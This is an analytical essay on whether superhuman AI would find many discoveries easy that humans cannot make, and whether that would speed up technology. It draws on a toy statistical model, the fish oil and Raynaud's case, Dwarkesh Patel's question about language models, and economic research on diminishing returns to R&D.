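# Discoveries within easy reach of superhuman AI but not of humans, and whether they would speed up technological progress

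## The argument, its terms and a numerical illustration

Low-hanging fruit is a common name for discoveries that take little effort for the mind looking for them. Researchers tend to begin with the problems they can solve easily, as fruit pickers begin with the branches they can reach from the ground. Once those problems are solved, each further advance takes more research effort than the last, in people, instruments and training. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to research. A field can keep up its old pace for a long time by hiring more and more researchers, but a fixed number of researchers will find less each decade.

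Which discoveries are easy depends on the kind of mind looking for them, just as the easiest fruit to pick is near the ground for a person but may be at the top of the tree for a bird. A mind with abilities unlike ours could find some discoveries easy that have defeated people for centuries, or that nobody has thought to look for. The difficulty profile of a kind of mind is how hard each possible discovery is for it. The unpicked stock is the set of discoveries that nobody has yet made but that a new kind of mind could make easily.

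Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at intellectual work, would be a new kind of mind in this sense. If its unpicked stock were large, its arrival could start a takeoff, a period in which technological progress becomes many times faster than before. Forecasters often describe decades of scientific and technical development happening within years or months. "Takeoff" is also used more narrowly for a rapid rise in the abilities of AI itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds still smarter AI, from a general speed-up of the economy or of technology. Either could happen without the other. AI might transform chemistry without getting better at designing AI, or it might improve itself rapidly while factories and hospitals changed little.

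### The argument of August 2025

In August 2025, a reader stated the argument compactly in a comment on Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates because AI improves its own software, without more chips. The reader objected to how the paper's model converts a smarter AI into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. The reader pointed out that the data behind such models describe what happens when a field adds more human-level researchers. There are almost no data on what happens when it adds researchers with very different, superhuman abilities.

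The comment then offered a thought experiment about a smart human who could memorise and understand the entire internet. This person would be unlike any normal human, and also unlike any group of humans, since no group holds all that knowledge in one head. They would come at the tree of ideas "from a different direction" to everyone who had searched it before, and might see a great deal of low-hanging fruit where we see none, including much that is nearly impossible for us to grasp. Past measurements of diminishing returns would therefore be a poor guide to what this person could achieve in a first year of research.

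The last step extends the point from one mind to a series of them. Each time developers build an AI more intelligent than any being before it, that AI might find another large batch of ideas that are easy for it but were close to impossible for every earlier mind.

The reader presented all this as a possibility and conceded that it is hard to know how many angles of approach the tree has. The reader also suggested that the best AI researchers might one day make advances in a month that no number of humans working in parallel could match. A footnote qualified this claim by adding that an extremely large number of humans might manage it, by something closer to brute-force search than to thinking.

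The argument gets its force from the fact that curves showing research getting harder measure only how hard the remaining discoveries are for the people who have been making them. If an economist finds that the number of human researchers in a field must double to keep up the pace, that figure depends on both the field and the researchers, so it can't be assumed to hold for another kind of researcher, such as AI. This seems right, but it only removes a reason to expect slow progress and doesn't supply a reason to expect fast progress.

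### What the argument needs

Five premises lie between the thought experiment and a takeoff:

1. Difficulty differs between minds, so that some discoveries that are hard for humans are easy for the AI.
2. The AI's unpicked stock is large.
3. The discoveries in that stock matter for technology.
4. The AI can pick them fast.
5. The stock is renewed, either by later AIs or by the discoveries themselves.

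The first two together give many new discoveries, and adding the next two gives a burst of new technology. The burst becomes a lasting acceleration only with renewal.

Few would dispute that the difficulty of a task differs between minds. A pocket calculator does long division more easily than any human. How much difficulty differs across the whole range of research remains an open question, and the thought experiment cannot answer it because it asks readers to imagine the enhanced person's discoveries and cannot count them. For the same reason, it cannot show how many such discoveries there are to make. Someone who thinks that human science has already found most of what its data permit can accept the story about the enhanced reader of the internet and still expect few new discoveries.

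Whether the discoveries would matter for technology depends on the field. The August 2025 comment was about AI research, where a better training method can be useful as soon as someone runs it. A theorem in pure mathematics may be just as hard to discover but have no effect on technology for fifty years. The reader thought AI research might come to depend more on understanding very complicated things, and that the best single researcher's ability would then matter more than the number of researchers.

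A discovery that is easy in the argument's sense, meaning that it takes the AI little thought, may still take a long time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. Adding any number of today's engineers, with today's tools, would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times over, before output rose. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run tests in parallel, but without one, adding engineers cannot eliminate the time these successive steps take.

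People have used the fruit picture to argue in opposite directions about renewal. An older forum post, *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, held that an AI improving its own code would pick the low-hanging fruit and then find new ideas increasingly hard to think of. According to the post, nothing guarantees that the AI's intelligence would keep up with the rising difficulty of further improvement. The August 2025 comment does not refute this, because it describes a different case, in which each new AI differs enough from the last to find new easy discoveries. In the post's case, the AI keeps searching the same set of ideas in the same way. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much a gain in intelligence changes the difficulty profile, and neither author had evidence on that.

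Renewal could also come from the discoveries themselves. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a result that depends on four earlier ones. Until all four exist, the result is out of reach, and even recognizing that it needs them may be extremely hard. Once they exist, it is merely very hard, and it may become easier still after someone solves a similar problem and supplies an analogy. The essay uses this to explain why a well-known problem can go unsolved through decades of work and then be solved by two or three groups within a month. A reader of the blog Experimental History went further and rejected the image of a tree. In this reader's version, Maxwell's equations and quantum mechanics were old fruit that went to seed and grew into new trees, whose branches now cross so often that a network is the better picture.

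Both are reasons to expect the supply of possible discoveries to grow as science advances. But they also apply to human researchers, who have met diminishing returns anyway. This growth helps the case for a takeoff only if new possible discoveries come within the AI's reach faster than the AI makes them.

### Neglected, scattered and beyond-reach discoveries

A discovery that humans have missed and an AI then makes could be any of three things, and they carry very different implications.

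A neglected discovery is one that humans could have made but did not, because they gave it too little attention or effort. For example, farmers bred animals and plants for desired traits for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed that nature selects among living things in a comparable way. Much of what Darwin and Wallace needed had long been available. Other discoveries are neglected because the question is dull or unfashionable, or because nobody will pay for the answer.

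A scattered discovery needs existing pieces of knowledge that no one person or team has all of. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (February 2025) reprints a question about this kind of discovery from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He asked why language models, which have memorised nearly all recorded human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure follows. The blog's answer in 2023 was a quip that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them. By 2025 this seemed less clear to the blog's writer, and Patel reported that he had received no good answers. The exchange predates the 2026 AI results in mathematics, so the claim that models have made no such connections is out of date, but the exchange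 is still a good description of what a scattered discovery would look like.

A beyond-reach discovery is one that no practical number of humans could make in a reasonable time. Suppose that finding a proof requires keeping ten thousand interlocking conditions in mind at once, and that the work cannot be divided among people. Hiring more mathematicians would then only slightly raise the chance that someone finds the proof by luck.

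"In a reasonable time" is an essential part of that definition, because everything is beyond reach if the deadline is short enough. The August 2025 comment described advances that no number of humans working in parallel could make in a month. An AI that found the same problems easy and hard as humans do, but thought a hundred times faster, could pass that test. It would do in a month what one person does in eight years, and, as Epoch AI's factory illustrates, a crowd cannot always compress eight years of successive steps. Such an AI would be very useful, but it would differ from humans only in speed, so a fair test of the claim about different minds gives the humans years or decades.

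The distinction matters because the argument has a weak and a strong form. The weak form says that AI would quickly make many discoveries that humans have not made, and discoveries of any of the three kinds would support it. The strong form says that AI would find easy a great many things that are nearly impossible for us, and only beyond-reach discoveries would support that. Humans could make the neglected discoveries by paying people to look, and the scattered ones by bringing the right specialists together or building better tools for searching the literature. An AI that made only those two kinds would be like a large, cheap and well-read addition to the human workforce. Past data on what happens when the research workforce grows would then be a reasonable guide to the AI's effect, which the August 2025 comment denied.

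The comment starts with one of these kinds and ends with another. Its enhanced person has read and understood everything, which would help most directly with scattered discoveries, and according to a footnote the idea is basically the same as Patel's point about connecting dots. But its conclusion is about ideas nearly impossible for us to grasp. That conclusion needs a further assumption, that holding enough knowledge in a single mind changes what the mind can think as well as what it can look up. This may be true, since human expertise seems to work partly this way.

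The weak form still matters. A few thousand neglected cures would be worth having even if humans could in principle have found them, and enough neglected and scattered discoveries might set off a burst of technology even if the strong claim is false. That burst would be more likely to fade than if the strong claim were true, because once an AI that finds the same things hard as humans do has worked through the backlog, only discoveries that are hard for both remain.

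### A numerical illustration

In this argument, AI being different from humans tends to get confused with AI being stronger than they are. A toy calculation helps to separate the two. It is an illustration, not evidence, since nobody has measured any of the quantities in it.

Suppose there are one million possible discoveries, and their difficulty for each kind of mind follows a normal distribution, so that most are of middling difficulty and few are very easy or very hard. Suppose also that humans have made every discovery that is more than 2 standard deviations easier than average for them, and no others. About 2.275 per cent of discoveries are that easy for humans, so humans have made about 22,750.

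Now add an AI of equal strength, which can also make everything more than 2 standard deviations easier than average for it. Its total is 22,750 as well. What it adds to human knowledge is that total minus the overlap:

new discoveries = (all the AI can make) − (those it can make that humans have already made)

The overlap depends on the correlation between the two difficulty profiles. If the correlation is 1, the profiles are identical and the AI finds nothing new. If it is 0, how hard a discovery is for humans does not help predict how hard it is for the AI. In that case humans have made only 2.275 per cent of the AI's 22,750 discoveries, or about 520, and some 22,200 are new. At a correlation of 0.8, which would count as strong in most research on people, the overlap is about 9,800 and about 12,900 of the AI's discoveries are new.

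A stronger AI can make new discoveries even if it has exactly the human profile. If it can reach every discovery more than 1.5 standard deviations easier than average, it can make about 66,800 discoveries. Humans can make 22,750 of these, so about 44,000 are new. The table gives the rounded number of new discoveries for these cases and for some combinations, including an AI that is weaker than humans.

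| What the AI can reach (standard deviations easier than average) | Identical profile | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than humans: 2.5 | 0 | 2,200 | 6,100 |
| Equal to humans: 2 | 0 | 12,900 | 22,200 |
| Stronger than humans: 1.5 | 44,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 |

Difference and strength are therefore separate sources of new discoveries, and either is enough on its own. In the top row, an AI that is worse at research than humans overall still makes thousands of discoveries that humans have not, as long as its profile differs from theirs. So when an AI makes a discovery that no human had made, this is weak evidence that the AI is the better researcher.

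Even at a correlation of 0.95, the equal-strength AI finds about 6,700 new things, nearly a third of everything it can make. This is because most of the discoveries within reach lie close to the cutoff, where a slight change in difficulty is enough to push one discovery out of reach and bring another in. But an AI of equal strength can make only 22,750 discoveries, however much its profile differs from the human one, so it can at most double the human total. Greater strength has no such limit. Without it, further gains would have to come from a second AI, which would add about 21,700 discoveries if its profile were unrelated to those of humans and the first AI, but none if it were a copy of the first.

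The strong claim is harder to meet than these totals suggest. At a correlation of 0.8, just over half of the 12,900 new discoveries are near misses for humans, meaning that people would have made them with a cutoff of 1.5 instead of 2. Only about 30 are harder than average for a human. At a correlation of 0, there are about 1,000 near misses and more than 11,000 discoveries that are harder than average for humans. If the AI has the human profile but a cutoff of 1.5, all 44,000 of its new discoveries are near misses. Whether a near miss counts as beyond reach depends on what it would cost humans to lower their cutoff by half a standard deviation, which could be a few more research grants or more than any society would pay.

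The example depends on several assumptions. It assumes that humans make every discovery within their reach, which rules out neglected and scattered discoveries. If humans had in fact left a tenth of their reachable discoveries unmade, an AI with an identical profile and equal strength would find about 2,300 new ones. The example also fixes the list of discoveries and the difficulty of each, although making one discovery often makes others easier, as the LessWrong essay describes. It leaves out the time and resources that discoveries take. Each further half standard deviation of strength would open up a larger batch of discoveries than the one before, because of the shape of the bell curve near its edge. This doesn't prove that progress accelerates, since the example leaves out how much harder it becomes to build an AI with each further half standard deviation of reach.

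Every discovery also counts the same. If humans looked first where the payoff was greatest, the AI's thousands of new discoveries could be worth less than the human ones. They could be worth far more if a few were as fruitful as Maxwell's equations. Finally, a single correlation covers all of science, but an AI might closely resemble human researchers in one field and hardly at all in another. Its new discoveries would then be concentrated in the fields where it resembled them least, and those might not be the fields where a lack of discoveries was holding technology back.

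## The case that a different mind would find many discoveries easy

Every scientific discovery so far has been one that a human brain could make. In the essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that all our inventions, ideas and theories "have gone through the birth canal of the human intellect", and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, there may be useful discoveries that human brains have been unable to make. Comparing humans with their nearest relatives gives the clearest sign that one kind of mind can easily do what another cannot do at all.

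### From chimpanzee to human

The human brain looks much like a chimpanzee's scaled up about four times, yet people have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees cannot grasp the number thirty-seven. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superhuman AI since the 1990s, emphasizes this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argues that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain and so build up knowledge over generations, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. On this argument, linear algebra is a discovery beyond chimpanzees' reach, however many of them there are.

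Yudkowsky found no sign in the fossil record that intelligence became steadily harder to improve. Natural selection did not need ten times as long for each successive gain. Our ancestors' brains also kept growing, although a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, each improvement in the brain's wiring would have let it shrink and do the same work with less energy. So extra intelligence kept bringing benefits, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should stop at the human level. But in evolution those benefits are measured in surviving offspring, which are a poor guide to discoveries. Yudkowsky's own example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was reputedly the cleverest person who ever lived but had one child.

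An obvious objection is that humans can talk and write, so each generation starts where the last one stopped. There are also far more humans than chimpanzees. Perhaps humans reached the Moon mostly because of this accumulated knowledge, and only a little because of the power of a single brain. A species can gain the ability to share knowledge only once, so an AI could not repeat the gain by crossing the same threshold. Yudkowsky answered that humans may be only one per cent of the way past the threshold, since they cannot copy a skill from one head to another as AIs could. He then granted that going from no sharing to a little might be worth more than going from a little to a lot. The printing press is evidence against that last possibility, because it only made an existing kind of sharing cheaper, yet the gains that followed it seem larger than those that followed writing.

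Another version of the objection is that no mind can think thoughts that are beyond humans. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think anything thinkable, so only speed is left to gain. Computer science lends this some support, because any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and unlimited paper counts as one. But Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who cannot understand linear algebra could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. The simulation would also take longer than anyone has, so it would not bring a discovery within practical reach.

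The comparison with chimpanzees shows that some discoveries are beyond the reach of some minds, but it is much weaker evidence about how many are beyond ours. Chimpanzees do no science, so they illustrate the step from no research to research, whereas AI would be a step from one kind of researcher to another. Nobody has an example of that second step. Yudkowsky was judging plausibility when he said he was "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past", especially for a species as young as ours.

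### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways in which a mind could surpass ours, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, though it may be no faster or better at the work they can do.

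Only the quality form has a new difficulty profile by definition. The other two could have the human profile and simply do more hours of work. Bostrom added that each form could eventually build the others, so they differ only in what they can reach directly. A crowd of fast but otherwise ordinary AI researchers might therefore produce a mind of higher quality. By the same reasoning, anything AI discovers is indirectly within human reach, because human civilisation is a large collection of minds that is now building AI. The claim that some discoveries are within reach of AI but not of humans has to be about direct reach, or it would be false by definition.

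### Which discoveries each difference would open up

A real AI would mix these forms, so it helps to take its likely differences from a human researcher one at a time.

Breadth of knowledge is the most familiar advantage. A scientist can read only a small part of one field, while a language model trains on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that this should matter especially in biology. Physics often requires reasoning your way to a formula, but biology is so complicated that discoveries depend on knowing a great many facts. Breadth mainly puts scattered discoveries within reach.

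Of the ways a mind could differ from ours, being able to hold a longer argument at once would lead most directly to discoveries beyond human reach. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognising a face, can involve only about a hundred successive steps, even if billions of neurons work on each one. Yudkowsky calculated that an ordinary processor of 2013 could run about a hundred trillion successive steps in a day. Running on a processor does not by itself give a language model that depth or reliability, because each word of its reasoning takes an enormous number of those steps. People work around their own limits by writing things down, inventing notation and dividing long proofs into short lemmas, so an argument is beyond them only if all these methods fail.

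AI's strengths and weaknesses might also resemble ours. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on psychological research in which experts succeed by learning which few cues matter and ignoring the rest. Machine learning works in much the same way, so an AI that became good at a task might see it roughly as a human expert does. The paper also lists professions in which experience produces real skill, such as weather forecasting and chess, and others in which it produces little, such as clinical psychology and stockbroking. Some professions in the second group provide too little feedback to learn from, and others involve predicting things that nobody can predict, so more intelligence might not help much. Discoveries that are easy for AI and nearly impossible for us are therefore most likely in subjects that follow regular patterns too complicated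 for a person to learn. The paper concludes that AI might master some of these subjects.

Speed matters most where thinking is the slow part of the work. Yudkowsky gave theoretical mathematics as an example and astronomy as the opposite extreme, where people who thought twice as fast would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". A fast mind can take on questions that people neglected because answering them would have taken a whole career, and it can make discoveries sooner that people would have made anyway. Yudkowsky did not expect speed to be decisive, and remarked that humans are the dominant species without having the fastest neurons.

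An AI could also work as many copies that share their results. Human groups do this badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several young chess stars. The crowd played much better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. (Yudkowsky, who used the game as evidence, later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussion forum, and said this substantially weakened the evidence.) Part of the problem, according to a comment on *New report*, Yudkowsky's post announcing his work, is that an extra player in a crowd of 5,000 spends most of the time on moves somebody else has already considered. AI copies could divide up the search properly, and they would not each need twenty years of schooling first. This would help with neglected and scattered discoveries.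 It would help less with beyond-reach ones, because identical copies would share the same blind spots.

The last difference is that such a mind would not care about fashion or a career, so it could pursue questions that researchers neglect for those reasons. A doctoral student needs a publishable result within a few years, and someone who spends a decade on an unpopular question may never get another grant. Yudkowsky suspected that habits of this sort largely explain why science has not sped up in proportion to the number of scientists. He acknowledged more charitable explanations, such as that the problems have got harder or that each discovery has to wait for the one before it. Those would hold AI back too. An AI also has an owner who decides what it works on, and it may have absorbed human fashions from human writing.

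So most of the list supports only the weak form of the argument. The strong form requires discoveries beyond human reach, and it depends heavily on how long and complex a chain of reasoning an AI can handle.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Whether neglected and scattered discoveries are common is a historical question. The best-documented example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold, leaving the skin white and numb. In the mid-1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago's library school, put together two groups of medical articles whose authors had apparently not noticed each other's work.

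The first group contained 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The second contained 34 articles on Raynaud's, which suggested that similar blood changes might help patients. It takes only a short inference to conclude from the two groups that fish oil might ease Raynaud's, but nobody had published that conclusion. The two groups did not cite each other, so a doctor who followed the references in one would not have found the other.

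Swanson published the medical argument in 1986 and an account of the two literatures in 1987. Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a clinical trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive oil placebo, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. Swanson quoted their conclusion in a letter to the journal that published his 1987 article. They had concluded that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm", the clamping of the blood vessels.

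This is a very clear example of a scattered discovery, but it has limits as evidence. The trial was small and its report was cautiously worded. The researchers may also have had the idea independently, since they justified the trial by saying that these fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. In that case, someone was about to make the connection anyway. One person with access to a library found the connection, but checking it took much longer. Two decades after the trial, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a review of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, found 20 randomised trials, of which only three tested essential fatty acids, the category that includes fish oil.

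Most importantly, Swanson's discovery was within human reach. He had almost no medical training, and he didn't need to hold two whole literatures in his head because he had a method for searching them. A mind with broader knowledge might find thousands of such connections or only a few dozen. We can't tell which from one success, because we don't know how many promising pairs of literatures lead nowhere.

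### Inventions that came late

Some inventions seem to have arrived long after people had the parts, and the usual example is the bicycle. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a two-wheeled machine that the rider pushed along with their feet. Mechanics in Paris fitted pedals to the front wheel in the 1860s, and the modern design, with two wheels of similar size and a chain driving the back one, went on sale in the 1880s. By then wheels were thousands of years old and cranks many centuries old.

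Perhaps nobody had thought of the bicycle earlier, or nobody believed that a person could balance on two wheels in a line. In that case it was a neglected discovery, and a cleverer inventor could have invented it in 1500. But the parts may not have been available. Riding a heavy wooden machine on a rutted road is little better than walking. A good bicycle needs light metal tubes, ball bearings, a cheap and accurate chain and, ideally, air-filled tyres, which John Dunlop introduced in 1888. There may also have been no market, as most people were poor and the rich had horses.

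The timing suggests that a missing idea explains only part of the bicycle's delay. Drais's machine needed only a carpenter and a wheelwright, and it was popular for a while on smooth paths, so people probably could have built it generations earlier. But after the idea became public, developing it into a practical vehicle still took almost seventy years. Intelligence alone would have shortened the first delay more than the second.

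The wheeled suitcase looks like a clearer case of neglect, but it may have come late because there was little demand for it earlier. Bernard Sadow applied for his American patent in 1970, the year after the first Moon landing, though his design needed only a suitcase, four casters and a strap. Earlier inventors had fixed wheels to luggage without much success, at a time when travellers could hire porters and did not have to walk through enormous airports. If demand was missing, nobody had neglected a discovery. Lists of late inventions probably overstate how many could have succeeded earlier, because in hindsight it is easy to see that an idea was simple and hard to see why it would not have worked.

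### Dwarkesh Patel's question

If scattered discoveries are common, language models should have found some early on. Their apparent failure to do so troubled Dwarkesh Patel, who first asked Amodei in the 2023 interview why models that know nearly everything connect nothing. Amodei thought the models were not yet skilled enough to put together what they knew, but were "just on the cusp" of it. He admitted he had no real answer to why their advantage in knowledge was not already producing results.

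Patel raised it again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked together on a scenario of rapid AI progress. This time he used the example of Swanson, who noticed that magnesium deficiency has effects in the brain resembling those of a migraine, and suggested treating migraines with magnesium. Swanson published that connection in 1988.

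Alexander replied that humans can't find such connections either. The words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" all come from an old root to do with luck, but hardly any English speakers notice until they read it in a dictionary. A connection is easy to check but hard to find, because the number of possible ones is immense. Patel objected that people do manage this. He cited David Anthony, who argued from shared words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse" that most languages of Europe and northern India descend from those of a single group, years before genetic evidence supported the idea. Alexander attributed this to a brilliant specialist's years of thinking about one problem and good hunches about where to look, and thought it had little to do with having all the facts in memory.

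Rough arithmetic shows how much the hunches matter. Suppose medicine consists of 10,000 topics. They form about 50 million pairs, and an expert who spent one minute on each would need some 400 working years. A government could pay for that, so finding a useful pair is well within human reach. Groups of three would take about 1.4 million working years, roughly what all the researchers in a very large country do in one year. Groups of four would take more than three billion working years, and even a machine that checked a million of them every second would need 13 years. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical for any mind, so an AI that found connections of this kind easily would need to be better than people at guessing which ones to try.

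Kokotajlo answered that nobody had seriously tried to make models look for connections. Developers had mostly not built software for this, and training to predict text does little to encourage it. Patel thought that Google DeepMind had tried, and suspected that the difficulty of setting up training for this task was itself a reason to expect slower progress. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was more pessimistic about the models of the time. Slashdot reported in March 2025 that Wolf called them "overly compliant helpers" that fill in gaps between known facts, when a breakthrough requires someone to doubt the facts and ask unexpected questions.

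In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern blamed two missing abilities. A model does not learn from its own work after training, and it does not think when nobody is prompting it, whereas people often have their best ideas while their minds wander. As a remedy, Gwern proposed a program that would repeatedly pick two items from the model's memory and prompt the model to connect them. A second model would judge the results and return any good ones to memory, where they could be paired with other items. This might build up useful groups of three or four without an exhaustive search. Almost all attempts would be worthless, and Gwern guessed that the process could make a model up to twenty times as expensive to run.

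How many easy discoveries are waiting for AI depends on which of these answers is right. If Kokotajlo and Gwern were right, the models already had the knowledge and lacked only one or two abilities, so the first AI with those abilities would start with a huge backlog of connections that nobody had looked for. Patel himself said that anyone who blames the models' failure on a lack of general intelligence should expect enormous gains once the models have it. Kokotajlo agreed that their scenario had largely left this out and might therefore be too slow. If Alexander was right, knowing everything is worth much less than it seems, and gains will come only as fast as AI's judgement improves. AI has made original discoveries since then, but that alone doesn't settle who was right.

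### What the historical record cannot contain

Humans eventually made every missed discovery in the history books, including fish oil and the bicycle. History can therefore provide many examples of neglected and scattered discoveries, but a beyond-reach discovery could enter the record only after some other kind of mind had made it. The record before AI would look the same whether there were millions of these or none. This is the weak step in the case, because late inventions are not evidence that there are ideas humans could hardly grasp.

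Yudkowsky observed that all the future technologies we can imagine seem to be ones that human minds could understand. He rightly gave this little weight, since human minds drew up the list. He also argued that the twenty-first century can do things that would have looked like magic in the eleventh, and that a smarter mind would seek out useful surprises and ignore the useless ones. But people in the eleventh century had much the same brains as we do. As Yudkowsky himself said, time separates us from them, and it allowed one discovery to follow another. The comparison therefore shows how far ordinary human minds can get in a thousand years. He also conceded that an argument from unknown possibilities is uncomfortable, because no observation could refute it.

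Games provide better, though indirect, evidence. Within about a decade of Kasparov's matches against the computer Deep Blue, programs on ordinary hardware were far stronger than he had been. Yudkowsky took this to mean that a brain can apply only part of its power to tasks it did not evolve for, such as scientific research. Chess shows that on some intellectual tasks, no committee of humans, however large, would catch up with a machine. But it has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most research lacks. The part of science most like chess is mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. An AI would provide direct evidence of discoveries beyond human reach if it solved a problem that many able people had failed to solve in decades of work, even though all the necessary knowledge was available to them.

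## The case that easy discoveries run out

In most fields where economists have measured research effort, it has grown enormously while the pace of progress has held steady or slowed. This is the main reason to doubt that superhuman AI would find a long run of easy discoveries. But the measurements cover only human researchers, so applying them to AI requires showing that the slowdown comes from the problems themselves and would affect any mind working on them.

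### The measurements

The best-known figures come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They used a formula common to many theories of economic growth:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the percentage by which something useful improves in a year, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip or the harvest from a field of maize. The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the cost of one skilled worker, so it includes money spent on equipment. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If a field improves by 5 per cent a year with 100 researchers, and later needs 200 to improve at the same rate, its research productivity has halved.

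Computer chips are the clearest case. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. By 2014, keeping this up took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 per cent a year, halving every decade. According to the magazine Asterisk, yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research aimed at raising them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Asterisk also reports that research effort across the American economy has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity now grows more slowly.

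The pattern is less consistent in medicine. The economists measured the years of life saved per scientific publication or clinical trial on a disease. For cancer, this number rose from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s and then began to fall. Discoveries in a young field may get easier for a while before they get harder.

### What the critics dispute

Few people deny that research effort has grown faster than progress. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) agree that this is true of agriculture but deny that it proves researchers have become less productive. One of their criticisms is that the formula for research productivity divides this year's growth by this year's researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises harvests over many years and also loses value, for instance when a pest adapts to a resistant crop.

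The delay can't explain the decline by itself. If research effort grows steadily and always takes twenty years to produce results, the measure is off by the same proportion every year and still declines. Knowledge losing its value could explain more. The larger the stock of knowledge, the more research goes into replacing the parts that no longer work, and the less goes into adding to it.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on a draft of the paper, raises another doubt by asking why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Growing at a constant percentage rate requires ever larger absolute gains. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles 21 times between 1971 and 2013, the last doubling adds about a million times as many transistors as the first. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each adds nearly 60,000 times as many transistors as a researcher in 1971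 did. Percentages are still the natural measure for a takeoff, which is a rise in the rate of growth. But "harder" here means harder to keep growing at the same rate, and researchers may be achieving more than ever in absolute terms.

The most serious criticism is that the formula uses growth to measure new ideas. Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who develop better seeds every year while farmers, unaware of the seeds or wary of the risk, keep planting the old ones. Harvests would stagnate, and an economist using the formula would conclude that the breeders had run short of ideas.

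Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to count ideas directly by matching American patents to census records of all private firms with employees between 1977 and 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. So did the number of breakthrough patents, whose wording is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research typically got about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the 2010s, it got about 4.8 per cent more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the growth that firms had in common, regardless of what they patented, fell.

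Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ones might matter more for growth. Their results are also consistent with discoveries running out in individual fields. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent by the 2010s, when firms in information, management and professional services had 66 per cent. Perhaps inventors kept up their rate by leaving old fields for new ones. If so, Bloom and colleagues could be right about chips and maize while Fort and colleagues are right about the country as a whole. How much AI could speed up progress would then depend partly on how many new fields remain to be opened.

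Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing had doubled since the 1970s. They argue that if research productivity in firms had fallen by 8 to 10 per cent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, managers would have noticed and cut research spending, but it has grown. Their own explanation weakens this argument, because they conclude that inventions now become obsolete faster as rivals replace them sooner. This means some of a firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense, and each firm may have to spend more on research just to keep its place.

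The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out an odd consequence of this dispute for AI. (Goldschlag, one of the patent study's authors, works at the group.) If Bloom and colleagues are right, growth is slow because each researcher achieves less, and an enormous number of AI researchers is the remedy. If Fort and colleagues are right, many more new ideas might not produce a boom. So the evidence that most supports the hope of finding more ideas gives less reason to expect those ideas to speed up technology.

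### Thorstad's pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to argue against the claim that AI will improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond any human. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are ever deeper and shrewder. He cites new drugs as an example. American regulators approved more than forty for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

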